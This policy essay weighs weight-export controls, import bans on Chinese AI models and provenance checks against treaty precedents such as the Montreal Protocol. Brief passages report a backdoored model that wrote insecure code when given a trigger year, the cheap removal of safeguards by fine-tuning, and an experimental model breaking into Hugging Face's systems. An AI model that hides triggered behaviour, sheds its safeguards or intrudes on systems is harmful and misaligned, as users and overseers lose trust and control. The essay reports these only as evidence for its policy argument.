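The precedent of encryption controls is discouraging for controls on published weights, but less so for closed models. A good programmer could write an encryption program from a textbook, so the US government was trying to restrict knowledge that already existed in many countries. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which few companies have. Stanford counted 59 notable models released in 2025 from the United States, 35 from China, and no more than eight from any other country, according to National Law Review.

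An encryption program also has to run on the user's own machine to be of much use, whereas a developer can sell access to an AI model for years without releasing its weights. Even if the weights are copied, running a large model takes much more hardware than running PGP, which worked on a home computer. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which is too much for a home computer and just fits in the memory of a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips.

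AI models also differ from encryption in the harm they can do. Encryption mostly protected its users, and the harm was that police and spies could read fewer messages. A model that gives real help with biological weapons could lead to the deaths of people who never used it, so a delay of a few months may be more valuable than it was for encryption.

### Why nobody can take back published weights

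Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can ask websites to remove them, but it cannot find or disable the copies on other people's computers. Those copies work without an internet connection or the developer's permission. National Law Review reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and that about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, are based on Qwen. Later safety updates help only users who choose to install them, and fine-tuning experiments cited by Gomes showed that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards.

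An agreement to control weights is therefore only as strong as its least careful capable developer. Suppose five countries can each build a certain dangerous model. If all five join and guard it well, each might have a 2 per cent chance in a given year of publishing it or losing it to thieves. The chance that it gets out somewhere is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 per cent

If one country stays outside and has a 50 per cent chance of publishing, the total becomes

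1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 54 per cent

Even if the other four guarded their copies perfectly, the chance would still be 50 per cent. With chip controls, by contrast, if four suppliers refuse to sell and a fifth does not, the buyer gets only as many chips as the fifth can make.

Chinese developers are currently the most likely to publish the weights of models near the frontier. CAISI judged Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier, and judged another, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind. An American export control on weights would therefore keep a capability scarce for roughly six to eight months. That delay would help more with cyber-security than with biology, provided that the developer let defenders use the model first.

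Export controls can stop a frontier AI model from spreading while nobody outside one company has matched it, because its weights can stay on guarded servers. Graylin and Rosenwasser's (2026) claim that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading is therefore too broad, but it holds for any capability that a non-member is able and willing to publish. Members could forbid their own citizens to use the published model, but people elsewhere would still have it. To prevent publication, members would have to keep the non-member from getting enough chips to train such a model, or persuade it to join.

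If China's final catalogue let officials refuse licences for the most capable open-weight models, China alone could stop most publication near the frontier. The promise of automatic licences suggests that it does not want to.

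## Import bans on AI services and products

Members of an agreement can forbid their own companies to buy or use an outsider's model, even though they cannot stop the outsider from publishing it. Such a ban puts pressure on the outsider to join, and it might also protect members from foreign software that leaks data or hides faults. It can protect members well even if it puts very little pressure on anyone abroad.

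Suppose a Canadian company sells bookkeeping software to small businesses. The software reads invoices with an AI model from a Chinese developer, which also publishes the model's weights. Canada belongs to the agreement and China does not. The scope of the ban determines whether the company can keep selling its software.

| What the ban covers | Who could enforce it | What they would have to establish | Main ways round it |
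|---|---|---|---|
| AI services supplied directly from abroad | App stores, payment companies, internet providers, public buyers | Who runs the service, and from where | Buying through a reseller, or running the model at home |
| Foreign models hosted at home | Cloud companies, model-sharing sites, public buyers | Which model the product grew out of | Renaming the model, or using private servers |
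| Any goods or services made with uncertified AI | Customs, importers, public buyers | Which AI every supplier used | False or ignorant declarations |

Trager and colleagues' import rule would apply to any AI product with an uncertified country anywhere in its supply chain. It would cover AI bookkeeping software with such a supply chain, for example, but not chairs made by a furniture company that uses the software.

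### Services supplied from abroad

In the simplest arrangement, the software sends each invoice to the developer's servers in China, and the company pays for every request. A narrow ban would forbid this. Apple and Google could remove the developer's app, card companies could refuse its charges, and internet providers could block its address. The service's origin is easy to prove because the developer runs it under its own name. But the company might buy the same answers from a reseller in a third country, and refusing card charges has no effect on a free website.

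Italy restricted DeepSeek on privacy grounds in January 2025. Its data-protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who already had it could keep using it, and the website still worked for many of them.

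South Korea had more success the following month. DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads there, changed its privacy policy, and returned to the app stores in late April. This is evidence that losing access to a market can change how a foreign AI developer behaves. However, a developer would find it much harder to accept inspectors or a limit on training than to make these changes.

The American ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, went further. In June 2024 the Commerce Department rejected the safeguards Kaspersky had offered and banned its new sales in the United States. From 29 September it also banned updates. Kaspersky closed its American business and moved about a million customers to another company's product, which some of them were surprised to find on their computers. The ban protected even customers who did nothing, because antivirus software is of little use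 without constant updates. The ban was a weak source of pressure. Kaspersky reported that its worldwide revenue grew by 11 per cent that year, and Washington had named no terms on which sales could resume.

Because model weights need no updates, the Canadian company can download them and run the model itself, beyond the reach of a ban on foreign services. Large companies already work this way. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Airbnb told Reuters that it uses a few Chinese models, but only through American service providers that keep its data separate.

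### Foreign models on domestic servers

The company now fine-tunes the Chinese model on 50,000 invoices and runs it on rented servers in Toronto, so no customer data goes to China. To stop this, a ban would have to cover foreign models hosted domestically. Large cloud companies would be the natural enforcers because there are few of them and they have a lot to lose from breaking the law. They could stop offering banned models, but they do not normally look at what customers install themselves, and the company could also buy its own server.

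Strict liability could even make matters worse. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, who argued that regulators should not scare the largest cloud companies away from Chinese models because this would "just drive startups to sketchier providers".

Governments have more control over what they use themselves. By February 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek on government devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order also covered contractors using state equipment and anyone using the state's wireless networks. These bans are fairly easy to enforce because an employer can see and block the apps on its own devices, but they don't address Chinese models built into another company's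 software.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to close that gap with an order against DeepSeek under a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces that law to a 2017 order that barred Kaspersky from federal agencies. The DeepSeek order took effect on 24 July 2026, and DHS published it on 20 October. Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders, but the civilian one is broader, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

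If the Canadian company had used a DeepSeek model and sold its software to an American agency's contractor, the contractor would have to find that out. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that many contractors must make a "reasonable inquiry", which extends to their subcontractors, and report anything they find within three business days. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies could apply for exceptions within 60 days of the order, which the DHS secretary will review every year.

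The stated reasons for the order apply more to DeepSeek's own app than to a model running in Toronto. DHS pointed to servers in China, the personal data DeepSeek collects from account holders, and the Chinese government's access to private companies. It also warned that the models might contain malware, but IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the research DHS cited had found weaknesses in the iPhone app. A company that runs the weights on its own servers avoids most of these risks but still falls under the order.

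Other Chinese models remain outside it. Reuters found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed regulations. If federal agencies can adopt a Chinese model this easily, a ban on private use would depend heavily on companies knowing and reporting what their software contains.

### How to prove a model's origin

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report with the House committee on China that a model can be renamed and passed through several products without anyone disclosing its origin. An inspector could use several kinds of evidence to investigate that origin.

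A cryptographic hash is enough to identify an unaltered copy of a model. The hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash. The delivery company DoorDash checks its model files this way, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the Canadian company's fine-tuned model would not match.

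An inspector who can open the file can compare the weights directly. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights are not closely related. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a fine-tuned model still closely resembles the original. Through such a comparison, analysts found that an image-reading component in a model from the South Korean company Naver was almost identical to one in Alibaba's Qwen. South Korea reportedly dropped Naver from its national AI programme for relying on components that were not its own, according to National Law Review. A company could defeat a simple comparison by rearranging a model's internal units, which would not change its answers, but researchers have more elaborate tests that allow for this.

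An inspector who can only use the product online has to ask it many questions and compare its answers with those of known models. This is much less reliable because developers train on one another's outputs. DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. The test might therefore classify a Chinese model as American. Distillation could also give an American model the traits of a Chinese one without copying any weights.

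The joint report's answer is partly paperwork. Among its recommendations, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, is an AI bill of materials, which would list a product's components much as a food label lists ingredients. Such records only work if every company in the chain keeps them. If a model passes through four companies, and each has a 90 per cent chance of recording its origin correctly, the chance that the final record is right is

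0.9⁴ ≈ 66 per cent

Weight comparisons could then check the records of products that matter most, such as software in hospitals or power stations.

The law would also have to define how much foreign content makes a model foreign. Singapore's national model SEA-LION and the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think are both built on Qwen. A strict rule would ban both even if Singapore and the Emirates had joined the agreement. European Commission guidelines offer one possible test. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a new model if the changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

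The Canadian company would not come near that. If it started from Alibaba's largest Qwen model and each invoice came to 1,000 pieces of text, one pass of fine-tuning would take about

6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (50,000 × 1,000) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

which is roughly a millionth of the original training. By this test the software would still contain a Chinese model. A developer could spend a third of the original computing to give a model a new nationality, but at that price it might prefer to train its own.

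### Goods and services made with uncertified AI

The widest ban would also cover goods made by the company's customers. If one of them were a furniture maker that kept its books with uncertified AI, customs officers in Japan, another member, would have to refuse its chairs. They could not detect the use of AI by inspecting the chairs. Members of the ozone treaty met this difficulty when they considered products made with banned chemicals but no longer containing them.

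Customs would therefore depend on declarations, and the furniture maker could rarely make an honest one with confidence. If it has 200 suppliers and each uses ten software products, it must ask about 2,000 products. Even if only one product in a thousand contains an uncertified model, the chance of at least one somewhere in the chain is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 per cent

Almost every manufacturer would breach a ban this wide, usually without knowing it, and officials could choose whom to punish. A government can shift the burden of proof to importers, as the United States has done since 2022 by presuming that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. But that rule concerns one region and a limited number of supply chains, while software is part of nearly all supply chains. Such a ban would also raise harder questions under trade law than a ban on AI services.

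A narrower ban can work where an industry has few manufacturers. The American rule on connected vehicles, from January 2025, bans software for communications and automated driving if its supplier has certain links to China or Russia. The software ban starts with cars of model year 2027, and a similar ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030. Carmakers must file declarations and keep evidence to support them. According to Business Today's *US lawmakers move to block Chinese automakers from roads until 2042*, the rule effectively halted most imports and American manufacturing of Chinese passenger vehicles. The rule was only part of the cause, since Chinese electric cars already faced a 100 per cent tariff.

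The vehicle rule also shows how hard it is to decide what a ban should cover. It exempts open-source software, unless a company has modified it for private use and not shared the result. If a government applied the same test to AI models, the Canadian company's private version could be illegal while the published original stayed legal. Ownership limits are also hard to set. A bill before Congress in December 2026 would write the car ban into statute and exclude makers with Chinese ownership of 20 per cent or more, falling to 15 per cent in 2030. An earlier draft set the limit at 15 per cent immediately, but lawmakers raised it after it threatened to shut out Mercedes-Benz, in which two Chinese investors together own just under 20 per cent.

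### Testing products instead of countries

The European Union's AI Act avoids most of these problems because it applies the same rules wherever a product comes from. A developer in any country can sell in the EU if it meets the rules, and the Act also covers systems that run elsewhere if people use their output in the EU. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and, if they have no base in the EU, usually appoint a representative there. Developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train generally have stricter duties on testing, security and reporting serious incidents, even if they publish the weights.

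The Canadian company's software and the model inside it would have to meet the rules, and it would not matter that the model's developer is Chinese. If the developer ignored its duties, the Commission could fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well enforcement works against a foreign developer that publishes weights and has no European assets.

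Unlike a ban on Chinese models, a product test gives every developer a way to enter the market. But it puts no pressure on governments to regulate AI at home. A company could sell a carefully tested model in Europe while training a more dangerous one for its country's armed forces, and European customers would have no reason to ask about the second. To serve non-proliferation, the EU's approach would also have to make access depend on the exporting country, as certification does.

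### The American debate over Chinese models

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a ban in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model became popular in the United States. His bill would have prohibited imports of AI technology and intellectual property from China, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations. Critics thought its broad wording might make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime. The bill did not become law.

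*DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, claimed that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, shaped its answers to fit Communist Party propaganda, and had very probably distilled American models unlawfully. The Decoder, citing Axios, says the Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models that summer, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, officials considered putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American companies that host Chinese models legally liable.

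Start-ups objected quickly. In the July letter to the White House, the start-up investor Y Combinator and its co-signatories argued that a ban would be a "tax on intelligence" for American companies while foreign competitors kept access. They cited a survey in which nearly half of founders used open-weight models in their products. The founders came from Y Combinator's network, so the figure probably overstates use in the wider economy.

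JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, argued that Washington should "regulate conduct, not code". He said it could prosecute fraud and theft, restrict chips, and choose not to buy Chinese models without telling private companies what to run. He asked how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative on a European server. He also pointed out that after an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems that July, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because American online models had blocked the work. Schnapper-Casteras has an interest in the outcome as a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI, but anyone who drafts a ban needs to answer his questions about derivatives.

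The joint House report of 20 November 2026 makes the fullest security case. It compares Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American telephone companies kept buying that equipment after a warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The report predicts that models will be harder to remove because nobody has a list of where they are.

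The report combines several dangers that an import ban would affect very differently. A ban on online services from China would help keep data at home. Hidden behaviour is a reason to restrict models on domestic servers too. In 2024 researchers led by Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found serious flaws in 19 per cent of the code that DeepSeek's R1 wrote in ordinary tests and 27 per cent when the prompt described an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental result of the model's training. Uren calls the report's account of hidden risks "a bit handwavy" and says companies should distrust every model, wherever it comes from. He notes that DoorDash already treats its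 models' outputs as untrusted.

Cyber-attacks are a poor argument for an import ban. The report says an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete cyber-attack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. It also describes break-ins at several South Korean financial institutions by someone using a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. These are serious reasons to worry about publishing weights, but a ban on use cannot undo publication and would mainly take the model away from people using it for defence.

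The US government has so far restricted only its own use of Chinese AI. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In a joint report, lawmakers urged the government to ban Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop agencies' cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. In November, the administration was considering a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, Hindustan Times reported, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

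Congress may change direction. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so the two Republicans behind the joint report will lose their chairmanships in January 2027. The measures lawmakers were trying to add to the annual defence bill concerned chip exports, not model imports.

### How much pressure a ban could apply

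An import ban hurts an outsider only to the extent that it wants to sell AI to members. The share of AI revenue it loses is roughly

share lost = m × b × (1 − r)

where m is the share of its revenue that comes from members, b is the share of those sales that the ban stops, and r is the share of the stopped sales that it replaces elsewhere. The table uses invented figures for three kinds of outsider and assumes that none of them finds new customers.

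| Outsider | Revenue from members | Sales to them that the ban stops | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells closed models online | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Publishes most of its models and sells some services | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Builds AI for its own government | 0% | none to stop | 0% |

China is closest to the second row. By the 80,000 Hours ratio, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 units for every 100 that OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Losing 18 per cent of that would cost the Chinese companies 1.8 units. The American companies sell closed models online, and losing 54 per cent would cost them 54 units, thirty times as much. The exact ratio depends on the assumed shares, but an import ban would clearly put more pressure on the United States than on China. A group of countries that wanted the United States to join an agreement would therefore have more leverage from a ban than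 the United States would have from using one against China.

Wide use of Chinese models does not change this much. Uren reports that in August 2026, 60 per cent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure excludes models that companies run privately, though OpenRouter's customers are probably unusually sensitive to price. When an American company runs the model itself, or pays an American host to do so, the Chinese developer may earn nothing. A ban would then not reduce the developer's sales, but the American company would have to spend weeks or months replacing the model.

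Even where the developer earns money, a ban could cost the buyer more than the developer. American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text. If the Canadian company pays a Chinese developer $1,000 a month and has to switch to the most expensive alternative, the developer loses $1,000 a month and the company pays up to $29,000 more. The company would normally find something cheaper, such as an American open-weight model from Meta or Nvidia. Better American models of this kind would make a ban less painful for members and the threat of one more believable.

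ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that releasing models openly has brought Chinese developers trust, brand recognition and users around the world "at the cost of revenue". Beijing also demanded that Washington revoke the DeepSeek order, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). So a ban by many countries would reduce China's influence, and perhaps lose it future customers. But this alone seems unlikely to persuade Beijing to accept limits on its most advanced AI, especially as Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to China's best models.

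Import bans could put more pressure on Chinese developers if those developers start to depend on foreign income. The joint House report says some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which suggests that developers want to charge for what they used to give away. State funds and cheap computing currently help them survive heavy losses. If that support shrank and foreign licence fees replaced it, members could withhold those fees. Members would also have a better record of who uses Chinese models, because paying customers sign contracts.

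## What other trade-based treaties achieved

A trade ban by one country puts little pressure on a foreign government, but when many countries impose bans together, staying outside an agreement can become more expensive than joining it. Economists worked out when this happens mainly by studying pollution, where countries are tempted to leave the work to others, as they are with AI safety.

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) estimated how much this temptation lowers carbon prices. A country with a tenth of the world economy suffers about a tenth of the harm from its own emissions, so if it considers only its own interests, it will accept a carbon price about a tenth as high as the worldwide harm justifies. Given countries' actual sizes, the average price would be about 12 per cent of the justified level. Ordinary treaties barely improve on this. In a simple version of his model with identical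 countries, the only stable agreements have two or three members, because a larger group sets a higher carbon price and each member then saves more by leaving.

Nordhaus therefore proposes a club whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 a ton, and put the same small tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated this for 15 countries and regions with a tariff of 2 per cent. If the United States alone stayed out, the tariff would cost it about $10 billion a year, while its extra emissions would do other countries about $16 billion of harm. Added up over all 15, the cost of staying out is $102 billion and the harm is $124 billion, so even a small tariff comes close to charging outsiders for the damage they do. He found that fairly low tariffs would bring in most countries as long as the agreed carbon price was no more than $50 a ton.

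These results come from simulations of a club that Nordhaus calls an idealised blueprint. They also depend on outsiders not retaliating, and he proposes amending trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation.

### When joining starts to pay

An invented example shows why the number of members matters so much. Complying with an agreement costs a state 3 units a year. Each member closes its market to outsiders, which costs an outsider 0.5 units per market. If the agreement has n members, joining pays when

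0.5 × n > 3

With six members, the state loses 3 units whether it joins or stays out. With seven, it loses 3.5 by staying out and 3 by joining, so it joins. The next state then faces eight closed markets and has even more reason to join.

The same arithmetic encourages states to leave a small agreement. With five members, each has only four partners, so a member that leaves loses 2 units and saves 3. This kind of agreement therefore tends to end up with nearly everyone or nobody. Its founders have to get it past the tipping point, which they can do with money. If rich members pay half of a poor state's compliance costs, that state will join once there are four members.

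So far the example assumes that closing a market costs the member nothing. In reality, members lose customers or cheap supplies, and a state that joins has to start shutting out the remaining outsiders itself. Suppose there are 20 states in all, and each member loses c units for every outsider it shuts out. A new member would have 19 − n outsiders to shut out, so joining pays when

0.5 × n > 3 + c × (19 − n)

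| Effect on a member of shutting out one outsider | Members needed before another state joins |
|---|---|
| Gains 0.1 | 3 |
| No effect | 7 |
| Loses 0.2 | 10 |
| Loses 0.5 | 13 |

When members of an agreement lose something by enforcing a trade ban, each is tempted to keep trading secretly, and states outside the agreement know this. If those states expect half of the members to cheat, they expect to lose an average of only 0.25 units per closed market. The agreement then needs 13 members before another state joins, even before counting what the newcomer would lose by enforcing the ban.

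Nordhaus's tariff belongs in the top row of the table. It raises revenue and can lower the prices foreign sellers charge, so a member gains by imposing it. He contrasts this with most sanctions, which also hurt the country that imposes them. A complete import ban raises no revenue, and sellers lose sales under an export ban. His results therefore support small tariffs on outsiders much more than they support the bans that governments and researchers have proposed for AI.

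### Whether outsiders believe the threat

Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that more severe threats are usually less believable. He gives two examples of enforcement with very different results.

In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union (EU) prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU's tariffs were due to start. The threat worked because the EU could carry it out alone and harm only the United States.

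The penalty in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, worked badly. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in one period had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But its target for the next period needed its consent, so it could insist on a generous one. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 per cent above its target, and its government had given up on meeting it.

Barrett thinks that adding trade penalties to a treaty like Kyoto might not rescue it. An effective treaty has to get countries to join, comply, and change their behaviour a great deal. Stricter enforcement may lead countries to demand weaker obligations to avoid the penalties. An AI agreement could have the same problem if its members set the training limit above any training run they planned.

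### How the Montreal Protocol recruited its members

The best evidence that trade penalties work comes from the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics.

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-members. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members had to stop importing the main CFCs and halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from non-members in 1990, and stop exporting these chemicals to them by 1993. Members also listed six groups of products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and agreed not to import them from non-members.

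The third planned stage would have covered products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. In 1993 an expert panel advised against it because some goods held traces that laboratories could find only at great expense, and others, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, held no detectable traces. The members took the panel's advice. An import ban on goods made with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.

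The Protocol also gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating its consumption of the chemicals, so CFCs sold to a non-member counted against the exporting country's allowance.

South Korea is the clearest case of trade pressure helping to bring a country into the Montreal Protocol. By 1990 it was making about half of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used and could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching to cost more than any help it would receive. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the planned ban on goods made with CFCs threatened its sales to the United States and Europe. It joined in 1992, a year before the members gave up that ban, so the threat may have worked even though nobody could have enforced it.

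Trade pressure was not enough to bring most other developing countries into the Montreal Protocol. Apart from Mexico, very few joined before 1990, although the treaty already included the trade restrictions and gave them ten extra years to comply. India and China said they would join only if they received adequate financial help. In London in 1990, the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. They gave it $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million to cover India and China. Membership then grew quickly, and by 1997 only 24 countries, with a total of about 120 million people, were still outside the treaty.

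This sequence fits the invented example well. The Fund reduced the cost of joining for two countries with nearly 40 per cent of the world's people, and once they had joined, the trade restrictions gave almost everyone else a reason to follow. The OECD considers it impossible to separate the Fund's effects from those of the trade restrictions, and lists other reasons countries joined, including public concern about the ozone layer and help with new technology.

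Barrett says that members never had to impose the trade restrictions because the threat was enough. The trade bans on the chemicals did take legal effect from 1990, but few important countries stayed outside the treaty long enough to suffer much from them. He thinks outsiders believed the threat because the bans benefited the members. Without them, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold their products back, taking business from the members' own companies and cancelling out the gain to the ozone layer. Negotiators later disagreed about whether they had written the restrictions mainly to recruit new members or to stop factories from moving.

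The starting conditions were also unusually good. In 1986 DuPont, the main American producer, said it could bring replacements for the main CFCs to market within about five years. The companies that made CFCs were well placed to make the substitutes too, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. Some users saved money. Texas Instruments cut its annual cleaning costs by more than $300,000 by redesigning the way it made electronics.

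### Non-members that comply

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions do not apply to a non-member that proves with data that it meets all the treaty's limits. A government that objects to signing for political reasons can therefore keep trading if it complies. The exemption also makes the restrictions easier to defend under WTO rules, because they penalise a country for its conduct and not merely for failing to join.

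de Anzizu (2023), in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, describes similar exemptions in two other treaties. Members of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, may trade with a non-member if it issues documents comparable to their own. Wildlife traders took advantage of this by sending forbidden goods through non-members to make them look legal. The members responded by accepting such documents only from countries that had told the treaty's secretariat which authorities issued them.

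The Basel Convention forbids members from trading hazardous waste with non-members unless they have a separate agreement with equivalent environmental standards. De Anzizu considers this exception a weakness because the secretariat has no control over how members use it. The United States has never ratified the convention but still trades hazardous waste with other rich countries under such an agreement. This has preserved most of the trade it wanted, so it has little commercial reason to join.

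De Anzizu works for an environmental law group and recommended such clauses for a treaty on plastics. Her cases show how exemptions can go wrong, but they provide little evidence of how many countries joined because of the trade rules. In an AI agreement, such an exemption would let Taiwan keep its trade without formal membership.

### Ozone clauses in trade agreements

Members of the Montreal Protocol have to ratify each amendment separately. Until a country ratifies one, the others treat it as a non-member for the chemicals that the amendment covers. Researchers can therefore study several rounds of joining instead of one.

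Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, tested whether regional trade agreements speed up ratification. They found 44 agreements with a clause requiring countries to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Montreal Protocol, then estimated how a country's chance of ratifying in a given year changed with the number of trade agreements and ozone clauses it had accepted.

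| Amendment | Higher chance of ratifying with a trade agreement | Further increase with an ozone clause |
|---|---|---|
| London (1990) | 36–45% | 22–30% |
| Copenhagen (1992) | 14–33% | 34–180% |
| Montreal (1997) | 5–61% | 10–112% |
| Beijing (1999) | 8–48% | 16–77% |

Each range gives the results of two statistical methods, and the ranges are wide enough to call for caution. The effects of the clauses were highly significant under one method but less reliable under the other. The preferred method allows for lasting differences between countries, but a government that has recently become keener on environmental policy might both accept an ozone clause and ratify sooner. The study also does not show why countries joined the original treaty, because most had joined before any trade agreement contained such a clause.

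Lundberg and colleagues also found that countries that signed trade agreements without an ozone clause went on to use more CFCs, though on average they stayed within their limits. An ozone clause more than offset the increase. But clauses that allowed trade retaliation had no greater effect than those that did not. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that most countries were already complying, so there was nothing to punish. The clauses may have worked mainly by reminding governments of a promise or by giving officials a reason to act.

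The latest amendment, agreed at Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced earlier chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases. WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol* counted 50 countries that had not yet ratified it. From 2033, members will have to stop trading HFCs with any country that still has not. The number that ratify as that date approaches should help show whether the threat of a trade ban persuades countries to join, because these countries already belong to the Protocol and are deciding only whether to accept the new obligation.

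### Cheating by members

Trade restrictions on non-members do not stop members from breaking a treaty's rules. By the mid-1990s, the Montreal Protocol faced this problem. Rich countries had stopped making CFCs, but poorer ones could still produce them, and trade in recycled CFCs remained legal. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, or diverted shipments to countries other than their declared destinations. In 1997 the OECD cited an estimate of 20,000 tonnes of illegal trade a year. Members responded by requiring licences for imports and exports among themselves, so that officials could compare the importing country's records with the exporting country's.

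A later and more serious violation involved CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, which members had agreed to stop producing by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that worldwide emissions had been rising since about 2012. In 2019 Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 worldwide emissions had fallen most of the way back to their level before the rise.

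China was a member, so Article 4 did not apply to it. The Protocol allows members to suspend a country that fails to comply, which could end its trading rights, but by 2022 they had never done so. They had deliberately designed the procedure so that they would help countries comply before threatening them. The members dealt with CFC-11 through scientific evidence, public attention and pressure on Beijing. It helped that the chemical escapes into the air, where stations hundreds of kilometres away can measure it, whereas a forbidden training run emits nothing as distinctive.

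### Nuclear trade and the exception for India

Under Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons, whether or not it has joined the treaty, only if the material is under international safeguards. These safeguards are inspections and accounting that show nobody has diverted the material to weapons.

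Countries could get easier inspection terms by staying outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members without nuclear weapons had to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while a country outside the treaty could buy a reactor and accept inspection of that reactor alone.

India's 1974 nuclear test showed the risk of relying on a buyer's promises. The device used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the group did not agree to demand inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear activities until 1992, after inspectors had discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. That requirement removed the advantage of staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 22 years after the treaty took effect.

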